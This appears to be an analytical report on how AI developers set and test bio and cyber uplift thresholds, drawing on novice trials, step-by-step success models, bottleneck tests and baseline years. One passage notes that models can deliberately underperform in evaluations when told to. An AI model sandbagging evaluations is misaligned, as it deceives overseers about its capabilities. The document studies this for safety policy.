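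The pilot is more useful for its observations. In an earlier version of the experiment, a model that could see and speak kept telling people to press a red button on equipment that had no red button. A technician would ignore that instruction, but a novice might spend ten minutes looking for the button. The o1 model did not seem to have this problem, though users complained that reading its long answers slowed the work down.

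Romero-Severson and colleagues conclude that uplift studies should give up on statistical significance and carefully record where and why people fail. That is good advice for learning how a model helps, but a developer with an uplift threshold also has to know how much it helps, and five people per group are too few to measure that.

### On written tasks, novices overtook experts

The results are very different when the task ends with an answer on a screen. Zhang and colleagues gave novices eight sets of biology problems, allowing up to 13 hours for the longest. Ten people without science backgrounds answered written questions, alternating between using models and using only the internet. Another 47, who had technical backgrounds and could program, worked on longer computing tasks either with models or with only the internet. The models included o3, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Opus 4, which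 was added partway through.

Novices with models did better on seven of the eight sets. Accuracy rose from about 5% to a little over 17%, a factor of about 3.4. The paper's abstract describes them as 4.16 times more accurate, but that figure is an odds ratio.

On the virology test that OpenAI also uses, novices scored 5.1% with the internet and 27.7% with models. Experts without models had averaged about 22%. Novices with models beat the experts on three of the four tests with expert scores. On the fourth, a molecular biology test, they scored 25.3% and the experts 32.5%. The first inference was therefore fairly accurate on these tasks. However, the experts had no AI and at most 30 minutes per question, and an expert with a model might have stayed well ahead of the novices.

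Even on written tests, novices using models usually scored lower than the models did alone. The best model by itself scored 49.2% on the same molecular biology test, almost twice as much as the novices who could use it. Zhang and colleagues found that people who deferred more to the models tended to do better, so some of the gap came from novices rejecting good advice. Novices also judged their own answers poorly. When people with models said they were 100% confident, their average score was about 45%.

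*ChatBench* (2025) shows the same loss outside biology. It compares people using a model with the model answering the same questions alone. People using GPT-4o were less accurate than GPT-4o alone on 57% of the questions and more accurate on 15%. With a much weaker model, Llama-3.1-8b, they were less accurate on 39% and more accurate on 44%. People seem to lose some of a strong model's accuracy but improve somewhat on a weak model's.

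In the UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, which covers models released up to October 2025, non-experts who used models to write laboratory instructions had 4.7 times the odds of producing a feasible set compared with people who had only the internet. The published figures don't include either group's success rate, so the ratio could mean a rise from 5% to 20% or from 50% to 82%. These would have very different implications for a threshold.

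### Why paper and laboratory disagree

| Task | Internet only | With models |
|---|---|---|
| Core laboratory sequence (Hong and colleagues) | 6.6% | 5.2% |
| Growing cells (Hong and colleagues) | 55.3% | 68.8% |
| Bacteria, first attempt (Romero-Severson and colleagues) | 1 of 5 | 3 of 5 |
| Written virology test (Zhang and colleagues) | 5.1% | 27.7% |
| Written test on human pathogens (Zhang and colleagues) | 10.4% | 41.3% |
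| Long virology task, key paper supplied (Zhang and colleagues) | 58.2% | 53.4% |

The tasks in the two larger studies differ in ways that closely match the four premises. The age of the models can't explain the gap between the studies' results, since both used o3, Claude Opus 4 and the Gemini 2.5 series.

Hong and colleagues suggest that tests built from expert-written questions may overstate a model's usefulness to novices, because the expert has already decided what matters, stated it in the right technical terms and left out the distractions. A novice who pastes such a question into a model benefits from the expert's wording. In the laboratory, a novice looking at a cloudy dish has to work out what to ask.

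Testers can partly correct for this. The UK AI Security Institute wrote questions that imitate how a novice would ask for help, with photographs of the kinds of problems a novice would meet. Models answered these questions far worse than experts until mid-2025, when they overtook the experts. This result strengthens the first premise but doesn't support the premise about carrying out the advice.

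After finding the right answer, which would be enough on a written test, a novice in the laboratory must also carry out the steps it describes, often several days in a row. This takes tacit knowledge, which people learn mostly by watching and practising and find hard to put into words.

The two kinds of task also leave different amounts of room for improvement. More than half of the internet group grew the cells, so a perfect model could have raised the success rate by a factor of at most 1.8. On the virology test, the internet group scored only 5.1%, which left room for a factor of nearly 20. The last row of the table shows how much the comparison group's resources matter. Zhang and colleagues gave everyone the published paper behind that task, and the advantage of having a model disappeared. The result is shaky because the researchers accidentally left out part of the instructions and some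 models refused to help. Still, a plausible explanation is that much of a model's help to novices consists of finding and explaining the right source, so it can't add much when they already have that source.

Finally, the models' high average scores on biology tests hid a weakness at a step that everybody had to pass. The models gave usable step-by-step instructions for growing cells but often made mistakes with DNA sequences. The UK AI Security Institute had also found that models struggled to design a complete piece of DNA, for example because they joined the parts in the wrong order.

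The institute reports one result that seems to contradict the trial in Massachusetts. In its internal studies, novices with a model could succeed at hard laboratory tasks, and those who used the model more were more likely to succeed. Hong and colleagues checked for this pattern only in growing cells, and found that heavier use didn't predict success. The institute has given no figures for a group without models, so its finding doesn't show that the novices succeeded because of the models. People who use a model more may also be more diligent, which could explain their higher success rate.

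### Help from a model that is worse than an expert

The second inference, that a model that matches experts will make novices succeed, fails because how much a model helps depends on the user's skill, and novices are far less skilled than the experts who set the standard.

*ChatBench* has numbers that illustrate this. When the same person answered a question alone and then with a model, the model led to the correction of 54% of wrong answers and the loss of 10% of right ones. If those rates were the same for everybody, a person who is right a share p of the time would reach

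score with the model = 0.90p + 0.54(1 − p)

| Score alone | Score with the model | Uplift |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 61% | +41 points |
| 80% | 83% | +3 points |
| 90% | 86% | −4 points |

The rates surely differ between people, since experts are probably better at rejecting bad advice. But a model that would slightly harm an expert's work can still greatly improve a novice's, so a developer can't conclude that a model is no use to novices just because it is worse than an expert.

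For the beginner with the piano, the model is compared with a manual, some videos and perhaps occasional help from a neighbour who plays. A model with half a master's knowledge that can answer the same question repeatedly, at any hour, might be the best help she has ever had. To use test scores to rule out meaningful uplift, a developer would have to show that the model adds little to those resources. A model could provide meaningful uplift while still being far less capable than a master.

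The premise that the test drew out the model's full ability is also doubtful. Vaccaro and colleagues warn that a model may deliberately underperform during an evaluation. The UK AI Security Institute found that models could do this when told to, but by late 2025 it had seen no sign of them doing it spontaneously. Even if the model doesn't deliberately underperform, a determined user who tries different prompts for months may get better results than the tester did in an afternoon.

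A score far below the experts' can still justify ruling a model below the threshold. If a model can't answer questions that an ordinary student finds easy, even after testers have tried hard to draw out its best work, it is unlikely to enable a novice to complete a project that most students fail. This inference becomes unreliable once the model is useful but can't yet beat the experts. In biology, the leading models passed through that range in about two years.

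### Ruling uplift out, or taking precautions

Developers combine the two inferences by first testing the model against experts and clearing it if it falls well short. If it doesn't, inexpensive tests can no longer rule out uplift, so developers must either run a human trial or apply the safeguards without one. In 2025, both Anthropic and OpenAI chose to apply the safeguards.

Anthropic's policy at the time made this choice almost automatic, because it required stronger protections both for a model that had reached a threshold and for one that Anthropic had not yet shown to be far enough below it. According to Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025), Claude Sonnet 3.7 didn't need the stronger protections, but the company began preparing them because it expected later models to get closer to the threshold. In May 2025 it released Claude Opus 4 with those protections and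 said it had not determined whether the model required them.

OpenAI took the same approach two months later. In *Preparing for future AI capabilities in biology* (June 2025), it still placed o3 below the High threshold but expected forthcoming models to reach it. OpenAI conceded that its assessments depended on hard-to-test assumptions about how someone would make a weapon. It was funding laboratory studies of novices on harmless tasks but didn't intend to wait for the results.

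In July, OpenAI released ChatGPT agent, which can browse and carry out tasks on a computer. The *ChatGPT agent system card* treats it as High in biology and chemistry but states that the company had no "definitive evidence" that it could meaningfully help a novice to cause severe harm. Boaz Barak of OpenAI defended the decision in Fortune (2025), calling it "deeply irresponsible" to release the model without comprehensive protections. OpenAI described the evidence in almost the same words for one version of GPT-5, and in September 2026 it again applied the High safeguards as a precaution, this time to GPT-6 Astra.

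These decisions are easy to defend with a little arithmetic. Let p be the chance that the model has really crossed the threshold, L the harm that safeguards would prevent if it has, and C the cost of the safeguards. Applying them is worthwhile if

p × L > C, or p > C ÷ L

If the harm is 20 times the cost of the safeguards, they are worth having whenever the chance that the model has crossed the threshold is above 5%. A developer that is 90% sure its model hasn't crossed the threshold would therefore still be right to use them.

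The calculation assumes that the safeguards work, and Zhang and colleagues give some reason to doubt it. Almost 90% of their participants with models did not indicate any difficulty getting around safeguards. Their silence doesn't prove that the safeguards failed, and some of the models predated the May 2025 protections. But if safeguards prevent only half the harm, the chance needed to justify them doubles.

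Adding safeguards as a precaution also changes the threshold in practice. OpenAI applies the High safeguards when a model scores so well against experts that the company can't rule out that it helps novices. This threshold is lower than the written one and is in effect an absolute performance anchor. A developer that has already added the safeguards also has less reason to pay for the trial that would show whether it needed them.

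### Did early reports clear models too easily?

Critics of the developers' earlier practice have a strong case that the evidence was weak. Vaccaro and colleagues found small samples, incompatible methods and missing control groups among the uplift evaluations by Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta. Some evaluations of chemical and biological risk didn't involve any users. For one generation of Gemini, Google asked specialists to judge whether the model could accurately answer 50 questions designed to provoke harmful responses. This test may show what the model knows, but no novices took part in it.

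The dates also support the critics. In the UK AI Security Institute's tests, models overtook biologists with PhDs on open-ended questions in early 2024, and a model first beat experts at troubleshooting experiments in mid-2024. Anthropic didn't apply its stronger protections until May 2025, and OpenAI still rated o3 below High that June. Developers used different tests, and models still trailed experts on some of them. But a developer that clears a model because it is worse than experts at some tasks should explain why those tasks are essential to a novice's success.

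These clearances are hard to judge afterwards, as o3 shows. OpenAI's decision looks lax because o3 was one of the models that lifted Zhang and colleagues' novices above the experts on written virology questions. But Hong and colleagues' participants also had access to o3, and they completed the core laboratory sequence no more often than people without models. The laboratory result is more relevant to OpenAI's threshold, which is about enabling novices to create a threat, so the decision was probably correct, though OpenAI made it before either study had appeared.

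Others worry about the opposite error. If test scores greatly overstate what novices gain, developers will restrict models unnecessarily, which will mostly affect students and researchers with harmless questions. Hong and colleagues' trial is the best evidence for this worry. Active Site ran the trial, and its *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?* says the result gives some confidence that the models had no large effect in mid-2025. It also describes a considerable gap between what digital tests had suggested and what models achieved in the laboratory.

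The trial supports only a limited conclusion because it measured what average volunteers did in four-hour sessions, with no homework allowed. Hong and colleagues caution against treating it as an estimate of the worst case, in which a few motivated people learn to use the models well. But their participants had some advantages that an attacker would lack, including a fully equipped laboratory and a supply of materials, so the results could either understate or overstate what an attacker could do. Anterola and colleagues tried to derive a numerical threshold for biology from the public evidence but gave up because there was too little of it.

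The models have also improved since then. GPT-6 Astra scores about twice as high on the virology test as novices using models did in Zhang and colleagues' study. No comparable laboratory trial with a 2026 model seems to have been published. A better model may well correct the DNA mistakes that held people back in 2025, and if those mistakes were the main obstacle, the next trial could find a much larger uplift. If the obstacle was mostly the novices' manual skill, a model that scores higher on the test will change little. Repeating the 2025 trial with the same tasks and current models would be the most direct way to find out.

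## How each threshold responds to uneven skills

In the Massachusetts laboratory trial, novices with models were ahead of those without at every step except the final step of the DNA task, but they completed the core sequence no more often. Hong and colleagues broke four tasks into steps and, for each task, estimated an 81% to 96% probability that models helped people get further.

We would expect results like this from a model with an *uneven skill profile*, one that is far better than people at some steps of a task and far worse at others. A project with several necessary steps fails if any one of them fails. But a test average hides the weakest step, because a high score on one part makes up for a low score on another.

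### Success as a product

If a task has n steps and all of them are necessary,

P(success) = p₁ × p₂ × … × pₙ

where each p is the chance of completing that step after completing the earlier ones. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025) uses this product rule to estimate how AI changes the risk of attacks, and so do Anterola and colleagues. Under the rule, small failure rates add up quickly. *The Novelty Bottleneck* (2026) calculates that someone who succeeds at each step 99% of the time will get through 100 steps only 36.6% of the time. At 95% per step, the figure is 0.6%. The whole task also can't be more likely to succeed than its weakest step, so a step with a 20% chance limits the project to 20% even if everything else is perfect.

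The small pilot study at Los Alamos illustrates the rule. Participants had to pass each of three days before starting the next.

| First attempt | Day 1 | Day 2 | Day 3 | All three days |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Internet only | 4 of 5 | 1 of 4 | 1 of 1 | 20% |
| With o1 | 5 of 5 | 3 of 5 | 3 of 3 | 60% |

Most of the difference came on the second day, when people had to pick a bacterial colony, grow it and switch on production. This is only weak evidence because so few people took part, and the control group's perfect record on day three comes from one person. Romero-Severson and colleagues therefore recommend splitting a task into segments that everyone attempts, including people who failed the previous segment, so that researchers could measure the late steps as well as the early ones.

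To predict how a person will do with a model, we need an assumption about how the two combine. The simplest is that the person gets the better of the two at each step:

p(person with model) = the larger of p(person) and p(model)

### Restoring an antique clock

Suppose restoring an antique clock takes four steps: identifying the clock, sourcing the parts, assembling it by hand and finding any remaining faults. Two hypothetical models can give advice, but neither can physically assemble the clock.

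| | Identify | Source parts | Assemble | Find faults | Whole task |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expert alone | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.90 | 66% |
| Novice alone | 0.50 | 0.80 | 0.60 | 0.20 | 4.8% |
| Model A alone | 0.95 | 0.70 | 0 | 0.90 | 0% |
| Model B alone | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0 | 0.20 | 0% |
| Novice with A | 0.95 | 0.80 | 0.60 | 0.90 | 41% |
| Novice with B | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.60 | 0.20 | 12% |

Model A multiplies the novice's chance of success by about 8.6, with a factor of 1.9 from better identification and 4.5 from better fault-finding. Model B is close to perfect at two steps but multiplies the novice's chance by only about 2.5, because novices are already good at sourcing parts and B finds faults no better than they do.

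Help with one step can multiply the total chance of success by at most 1 ÷ p, where p is the person's own chance at that step. For the novice, this limit is 5 for fault-finding and 1.25 for sourcing parts. On similar grounds, *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* saved its experts' time by leaving out questions about any factor with at least an 85% chance without AI, where the limit is at most 1.18.

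Suppose a developer tests both models with a written exam on the first two steps, which are the easiest to turn into questions. The expert averages 90%, B scores 99% and A scores 82.5%, but A adds 36 percentage points to the novice's chance of success and B adds only 7. If the developer relied on the exam, it would put safeguards on B and release A without them.

Novices often don't get the full benefit of a model. If this novice gets only half of A's advantage at each step, identification rises to 0.725 and fault-finding to 0.55, and the chance of success is 19% instead of 41%. That is still higher than the novice's chance with perfect use of B.

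### Triggering too early or too late

Suppose the concern is novices, and safeguards are due when a model raises a novice's chance of success by 20 percentage points. By that standard, only A needs safeguards. A threshold triggers late if A doesn't cross it, and early if B does.

| Invented threshold | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Restores the clock alone 10% of the time | Not crossed (0%) | Not crossed (0%) |
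| Beats the expert on the written exam | Not crossed (82.5%) | Crossed (99%) |
| Beats the expert's average over all four steps | Not crossed (64%) | Not crossed (55%) |
| Adds 20 points to a novice's chance | Crossed (+36) | Not crossed (+7) |
| Adds 10 points to an expert's chance | Not crossed (+4) | Crossed (+14) |

The end-to-end performance threshold triggers late because A can't do one step, assembly, that any novice can do. If the developer connects A to a robot arm that assembles clocks as well as a novice does, A's success rate working alone rises from 0% to 36%. A novice with A still succeeds 41% of the time. The threshold would trigger because of the arm, which made no difference to the novices the threshold was supposed to be about. For harm without a human user, though, the timing would be right, since A couldn't restore a clock alone until it had the arm.

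In the AI Security Institute's 32-step network exercise, the end-to-end score stayed at zero even as models completed more steps. According to figures Anterola and colleagues collected, Claude Opus 4.5 averaged 11 steps and Claude Opus 4.6 averaged 16, but neither finished a single run. A person who could get Opus 4.6 past the point where it got stuck might have found it very useful. We can't tell from these results, because the steps come in a fixed order and a run that ends at step 16 doesn't test the remaining 16. Splitting the exercise into segments, as Romero-Severson and colleagues recommend for people, would help here too, since testers could start a model at step 17 and see how far it gets.

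Anterola and colleagues propose a minimum threshold for cybersecurity that would trigger once a model's rate of finishing the exercise is distinguishable from zero. To prevent one lucky run from triggering the threshold, they require the lower end of a confidence interval to be above zero. But with the Clopper–Pearson method they chose, the lower end is above zero after any success. One success in ten runs puts it at about 0.25%. Their threshold would therefore trigger on the first completed run, which is as early as an end-to-end threshold can trigger but still too late for a model like A.

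A person can make an unreliable model useful just by checking its work and repairing its mistakes. *The Novelty Bottleneck* gives a formula for how often someone must check. If a model succeeds at 99% of steps, a check every ten steps keeps each stretch at least 90% reliable. Someone who can spot and repair mistakes at those checks could complete most 100-step projects with the model, which would finish only about a third of them on its own.

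### Averages and selected tests

An average can be misleading even when the test covers every step. Suppose a third model scores 0.64 at each of the four steps, which gives it the same average as A. Working alone, it restores the clock 17% of the time, while A never does. But a novice with this third model succeeds only 21% of the time, about half as often as a novice with A. The chance of succeeding alone is the product of the step scores, which for a given average is largest when the scores are equal. An uneven profile is often better for helping someone, because the person can cover the weak steps.

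If a test covers only some of the steps, the result depends on which ones. Anterola and colleagues find that biology tests cluster around the early stages, which mostly require information, and that there are no agreed tests for the last stages, where the barriers are more practical. Like the written exam on the first two steps of the clock, such tests could trigger a threshold early. The virology score rose from about 35% for Claude Opus 4 to 38% for Opus 4.5 and 42% for Opus 4.6. In Anthropic's uplift trials, people with Opus 4 scored 1.82 times as high as people without it, and the ratio for Opus 4.5 was 1.97. But Anthropic judged Opus 4.6 slightly less helpful than Opus 4.5. Anterola and colleagues warn that the trials were small and that their results may be little more than noise. Even so, the trials don't support treating a higher test score as proof of more help.

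In cybersecurity, the choice of tests could have the opposite effect. Rodriguez, Popa and colleagues (2025) found in *A Framework for Evaluating Emerging Cyberattack Capabilities of AI* that tests concentrated on exploiting flaws and often overlooked other phases of an attack, such as avoiding detection, where models showed significant potential. If a model helps most in a phase that nobody tests, a threshold based on the tests will trigger late.

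### Whose gaps the model fills

An uplift threshold avoids these errors only for the people it covers. Model A raises the expert's chance of restoring the clock from 66% to 69%, because identification is the only step at which A is better than the expert. Model B raises it to 79%. In percentage points, A helps the novice ten times as much as the expert, while B helps the expert twice as much as the novice. Experts can already find faults, so they benefit from B's strengths without being held back much by its weakness at that step.

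Measured as a ratio, B helps the novice more, since it multiplies the novice's chance by 2.5 and the expert's by only 1.2.

The Frontier Model Forum's *Managing Advanced Cyber Risks in Frontier AI Frameworks* (2026) finds that the companies' cybersecurity thresholds focus on attackers with little skill and generally don't address highly skilled, well-resourced groups. The Forum suggests that such groups may get less immediate value from AI but concedes that they could do great harm. Model B shows why it isn't safe to assume that skilled groups get less immediate value. B gives experts 14 extra successes per 100 attempts but would never cross a novice threshold of 20 points.

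The same report identifies two thresholds that most companies share, one for helping non-experts and one for carrying out whole attacks without people. Having both makes sense when skills are uneven, because a model that can't do one step of an attack can still cross the first, and a model that acts without a user can cross the second. But neither threshold covers a model that mainly helps experts and can't finish an attack alone.

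*Position* (2026), which models how AI affects productivity at work, also gives a theoretical reason to expect different people to benefit at different steps. It proposes that novices gain more from AI on tasks where it is reliable, while skilled people gain more on tasks where it isn't, because they can detect and correct its errors. This prediction comes from the paper's equations rather than from measurements, but it is consistent with the trouble that novices in the laboratory had with wrong DNA sequences.

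### What changes without the simple assumptions

The clock example assumes that a novice always uses the better of the two skills and has one try at each step, and that being good at an earlier step doesn't make success at a later one more likely. None of these assumptions is quite true of real people. The table shows how changing one assumption at a time affects the chance of success.

| Assumption | Novice alone | With A | With B |
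|---|---|---|---|
| Original example | 4.8% | 41% | 12% |
| Novice captures half of the model's advantage | 4.8% | 19% | 8% |
| Novice follows the model at every step except assembly | 4.8% | 36% | 12% |
| Novice and model get separate chances at each step | 4.8% | 51% | 21% |
| Three tries at each step | 40% | 93% | 46% |
| The same people tend to succeed at every step | 20% | 60% | 20% |

A stays ahead of B in every row, but the uplift from A ranges from 14 to 53 points. The example therefore shows fairly reliably which model helps novices more, but it is a poor guide to whether A crosses a given numerical threshold.

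**Misleading advice.** In the third row, the novice trusts A about parts despite having better judgement, which lowers success by 5 points. If A were right about parts only 10% of the time and the novice still followed it, success would fall to 5.1%, eliminating almost all of the benefit from A's excellent fault-finding. When a model is confident in an area where it is weak, its usefulness can depend largely on whether the user can recognise that weakness.

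**Working together.** The fourth row assumes that the novice and the model each sometimes succeed where the other fails, and that the novice can tell which answer is right. If the novice finds faults 20% of the time and A finds them 90% of the time, at least one of them finds them 92% of the time (0.2 + 0.9 − 0.2 × 0.9 = 0.92). Together they can therefore do better than the more skilled of the two would alone. In practice, people working with a model often do worse than that, as Zhang and colleagues found when models alone beat novices who were using them.

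**Retries.** With three tries at each step, the novice alone succeeds 40% of the time. The uplift from A grows from 36 points to 53, but the ratio falls from 8.6 to 2.3. Allowing retries in a trial can therefore make a model look more helpful when uplift is measured as a difference and less helpful when it is measured as a ratio. Retries don't help a model that has no chance of completing a step, so A alone still never restores the clock. They also help people only if they notice that they have failed. In Hong and colleagues' cell-growing task, people with models needed fewer attempts to succeed.

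**Linked steps.** The product rule works even when the steps aren't independent, as long as each probability takes the earlier successes into account. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* does this by asking experts how likely an attacker is to succeed at a step after succeeding at the one before. But a developer who measures each step separately and multiplies the averages can get the wrong overall success rate. If some novices are better with clocks than others, those who manage the hard steps will mostly manage the easy ones too. In the extreme case, the same 20% of novices who can find faults can do everything else, so 20% succeed overall instead of 4.8%. Model B then doesn't raise the success rate, because it helps only with steps that these people could already do.

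**Handovers.** The example also ignores the effort of passing work between a person and a model. *Chaining Tasks, Redefining Work* (2026), an economics paper on automation, describes a job with four steps, two of which AI does comparatively well. If those two steps are next to each other, a firm can automate them and check the result once. If they alternate with the other two, each needs its own check, and in the paper's example the firm does better using no AI. Both arrangements would score the same under a threshold based on the share of steps a model can do.

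### Testing the bottleneck

If one weak step can decide the outcome, developers could base their tests or thresholds on that step. A *bottleneck* is a step that stops many people who would otherwise succeed. In its 2025 report on capability assessments, the Frontier Model Forum describes "bottleneck assessments", in which experts identify the main barriers to harm and developers test whether a model removes them. If the model clearly leaves an important barrier in place, the developer can conclude that the risk is low. If it removes all the barriers, the developer may add safeguards or simulate a larger part of the task from start to finish.

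For the clock, testing fault-finding alone would be enough to assess both models correctly. A scores 0.90, as high as the expert, and B scores 0.20, no better than a novice. The test measures absolute performance, but it works as a guide to uplift because the tester chose the step by looking at what novices can't do. It also costs much less than running a human trial for each new model, because the tester needs to measure novices' weaknesses only once, unless novices' abilities change.

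The method fails if the experts choose the wrong bottleneck or overlook a way around it. Suppose the novice has a neighbour who can find the fault half the time when the novice can't. The novice's chance at that step rises from 0.2 to 0.6, and the chance of restoring the clock rises to 14% without AI and 35% with B. The uplift from B triples from 7 points to 21, which crosses the 20-point threshold, although B hasn't changed and still fails the fault-finding test. Anterola and colleagues make a similar point about biology, where some stages have several possible routes, so treating them as a single barrier understates the chance of success. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) describes the general principle using *complements*, inputs that are of little use without each other. The more complementary the inputs are, the more easily a shortage of one limits the overall result.

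A second model can also help a novice get around the bottleneck. The Frontier Model Forum warns that developers usually assess models one at a time and may miss what people could do by combining them. A novice with both A and B succeeds 53% of the time. B adds 7 percentage points for a novice without A but 12 for one who already has it. A developer that cleared B after assessing it alone would have underestimated how much it adds when A is also available.

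Experts may also disagree about where the bottleneck is, or it may move. Anterola and colleagues note that experts estimated the largest uplift from AI in the early stages of a ransomware scenario, while the stages that held models back in the 32-step exercise came later. In biology, they think automation is already weakening some of the practical barriers. A list of bottlenecks therefore needs a date after which it is no longer relied on.

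### Setting a threshold by steps

Rodriguez and colleagues at Google DeepMind propose measuring how much a model reduces the cost of each bottleneck in a cyberattack. They chose seven typical kinds of attack from more than 12,000 attempts to use AI in real cyberattacks, then used incident data and expert interviews to find the hardest stages. Their tests measure how long a model takes, how often it succeeds, how much expertise its user needs, and how easily it can repeat the work on other targets. They use the results to score the overall reduction in cost.

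This approach adds up the time each step takes instead of multiplying, so it suits tasks that people can keep trying until they succeed. If fault-finding takes a novice 40 hours and identification takes 2, halving the first saves 20 hours and halving the second saves 1. The paper's results are badly out of date, since they come from an early version of Gemini 2.0 Flash that solved 11 of 50 challenges. The method is still useful, but it doesn't specify how high a score must be before safeguards are due.

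*Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* estimates the probabilities directly by asking experts how each step would change if a model could solve a given test problem. For one ransomware scenario, each of nine experts gave 50 estimates with ranges and reasons. The process can take weeks or months. The paper also used Claude Sonnet 4.5 to simulate experts. Their probabilities were within 6% of the human ones on average, but their estimates of quantities, such as the number of attackers, were often much lower. As a result, the human experts' estimates of the increase in total risk were sometimes more than ten times the simulated experts' estimates.

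Errors in the estimates for each step can also compound. If an expert overestimates every probability by 10%, the estimate for a four-step task will be 46% too high, and the estimate for a ten-step task will be 2.6 times the true value. The paper is right to call its results illustrative, since whether a model crossed a threshold based on them could depend on which experts the developer asked.

The most explicit proposal for a bottleneck threshold comes from Anterola and colleagues' work on biology. Their threshold would trigger if a simulation based on expert estimates showed that a model multiplied the chance of success by an agreed factor, such as 2. The uplift would also have to be concentrated in the bottleneck stages, so that gains in the early, information-based stages couldn't trigger it. They don't claim that anyone could apply this threshold today, since nobody has produced the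 necessary estimates.

They justify the second condition by saying that gains at the early stages leave the overall chance of success unchanged. But by their own product rule, doubling the chance of passing any stage doubles the overall chance. Model B doesn't help with the novice's weakest step but still multiplies the novice's overall chance by 2.5, so it would meet the first condition and fail the second. Their claim would be true if the bottleneck were impossible to pass, or if the steps were so closely linked that only people who could pass the bottleneck ever succeeded, as in the last row of the earlier table. Anterola and colleagues acknowledge that experts haven't settled how closely the stages are linked. Until they do, it seems safer to base the threshold on the estimated total uplift and use the steps to explain where that uplift comes from.

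The Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier AI Biosafety Thresholds* (2025) also advises developers to consider a model's abilities together because they may reinforce one another, but it gives no rule for combining the results. The product rule is an obvious candidate, and its result could be given as a range to reflect uncertainty about how people use models and how closely the steps are linked.

Knowing which step matters most can also make safeguards less burdensome. If A's developer blocks help with fault-finding but allows everything else, the novice's chance of restoring the clock falls from 41% to 9%, and people who only want to identify a clock are unaffected. For cyberattacks, the Frontier Model Forum similarly recommends concentrating safeguards on the steps that are hardest for attackers. Blocking fault-finding help works only if novices can't get equally good help from another model.

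## What happens when the human comparison group changes

A threshold that compares a model with people can give different results in different years even if the model stays the same. Suppose the task is to transcribe a family letter in old German handwriting, which most people today can't read. Beginners now have better free software than beginners had in 2021. Archivists may have become slower at reading the script by eye because software does most of the reading for them. Researchers may also struggle to find people willing to do the task without AI.

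Better tools increase what beginners can achieve, so a developer has to decide whether to include those tools in the baseline. Changes in people's skill can make a threshold easier or harder to cross. A shortage of volunteers makes a model's effect harder to measure but doesn't change how dangerous the model is.

### Two baselines for one model

Suppose 5% of beginners could transcribe the letter with 2021 tools, 15% can with today's free tools, and 20% can with a new model.

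| Compared with | Without the model | With the model | Difference | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tools of 2021 | 5% | 20% | 15 points | 4 times |
| Today's free tools | 15% | 20% | 5 points | 1.33 times |

If safeguards are required when a model doubles beginners' chance of success, this model crosses the threshold under the fixed-year baseline but not under the current one. Free tools have tripled the success rate since 2021, and the new model multiplies it by another 1.33, which brings it to four times the 2021 rate.

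The fixed-year figure therefore includes progress that the new model's developer did not contribute to. If the developer withheld the model, beginners would go back to 15%, not 5%. But if the task were dangerous, the public would face the whole fourfold increase, whoever caused it.

Developers use different baselines. OpenAI uses a 2021 baseline for biology and chemistry, and Anthropic's threshold for novel weapons gives 2023 as an example. According to the Frontier Model Forum's *Risk Taxonomy and Thresholds for Frontier AI Frameworks* (2025), Microsoft compared its models with currently available tools, including open-weight models. Amazon compared its models with other publicly available research and existing tools.

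The test may also use a different baseline from the policy. Amazon's wording seems to include free chatbots, but Gupta and colleagues gave their control group only a traditional search engine. A control group with chatbots would probably have done better, so the measured uplift would have been smaller. This makes their three findings of no material uplift more convincing, since the weaker comparison should have made uplift easier to find. Their one positive finding is weaker evidence of what the model adds to the tools people have now.

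### Ten releases that each add a little

The choice of baseline matters most when models improve in many small steps. Suppose beginners start with a 5% chance of success, and each of ten releases makes them 1.2 times as likely to succeed as they were with the previous one.

| Release | Success | Compared with the previous release | Compared with the start |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 5% | | |
| 1 | 6% | 1.2 times | 1.2 times |
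| 4 | 10.4% | 1.2 times | 2.1 times |
| 7 | 17.9% | 1.2 times | 3.6 times |
| 10 | 31.0% | 1.2 times | 6.2 times |

The fourth release crosses a threshold set at a doubling if the baseline stays fixed at the start, but no release crosses it if the developer compares each one with the previous release. No release would cross a threshold of 10 percentage points either, because the largest step, from the ninth release to the tenth, is only about 5 points. The Frontier Model Forum calls this "risk creep".

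A developer can also avoid a threshold, even unintentionally, by releasing models more often. Four releases that each multiply the success rate by 1.19 together double it without crossing a threshold that a single release with the same total gain would cross. OpenAI said in its 2025 framework that it could already deploy better models more often than ever.

Small steps are also very hard to detect in a trial. By the earlier approximation for trials of success rates, detecting the step from 5% to 6% at 80% power requires more than 8,000 people per group, and detecting the last step, from 25.8% to 31.0%, requires about 1,200. Detecting the whole rise from 5% to 31% requires only about 30. A developer that ran an ordinary trial of each release against its predecessor could easily find "no significant uplift" ten times in a row while beginners became six times as likely to succeed.

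### The case for a fixed year

According to the Frontier Model Forum, the main argument for a fixed year is that it avoids a "shifting goalpost". As general resources improve, each new model may seem to add no more than the last, even though its absolute abilities are becoming dangerous. Comparing each model with the resources available in a fixed year shows the accumulated change.

OpenAI's "net new" test excludes outcomes that people can already achieve without frontier AI. It applies to the outcome as described, "including at that scale, by that threat actor, or for that cost". A correct transcription of an old German letter isn't net new, because archivists have always been able to read such letters, but it might be net new for beginners to transcribe 10,000 of them in an afternoon for a few dollars.

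The net new test uses 2021 only as an example, but OpenAI's High threshold for biology and chemistry sets the baseline as unlimited access to tools available in 2021. Suppose a museum published a free course in 2025 that taught half of all beginners to read the script. The course could count as an existing tool under the net new test because it involves no frontier AI. The 2021 baseline would exclude it, so a model that taught people no more than the course would still seem to provide a large uplift.

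One weakness of a fixed-year baseline is that it excludes all later progress, not just progress in AI. The Forum similarly objects that the threats a framework covers can change for reasons unrelated to AI. A developer could reduce the problem by updating the non-AI tools in its baseline every year and leaving out frontier models. This baseline would be harder to describe than "the tools of 2021", but the developer could use it to measure how much AI has added.

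Meta's framework also used the phrase "net new" in 2025, but its comparison resources included other frontier models, according to the Frontier Model Forum. If a rival's model already let beginners transcribe letters cheaply, that outcome could be net new under OpenAI's test but not under Meta's.

A developer that keeps to a fixed year has to maintain its safeguards even if rivals don't, and the Forum doubts that developers can sustain this without common standards. Safeguards can be expensive. For example, Constantin reported in August 2026 that OpenAI's new monitoring adds about 20% in computing overhead.

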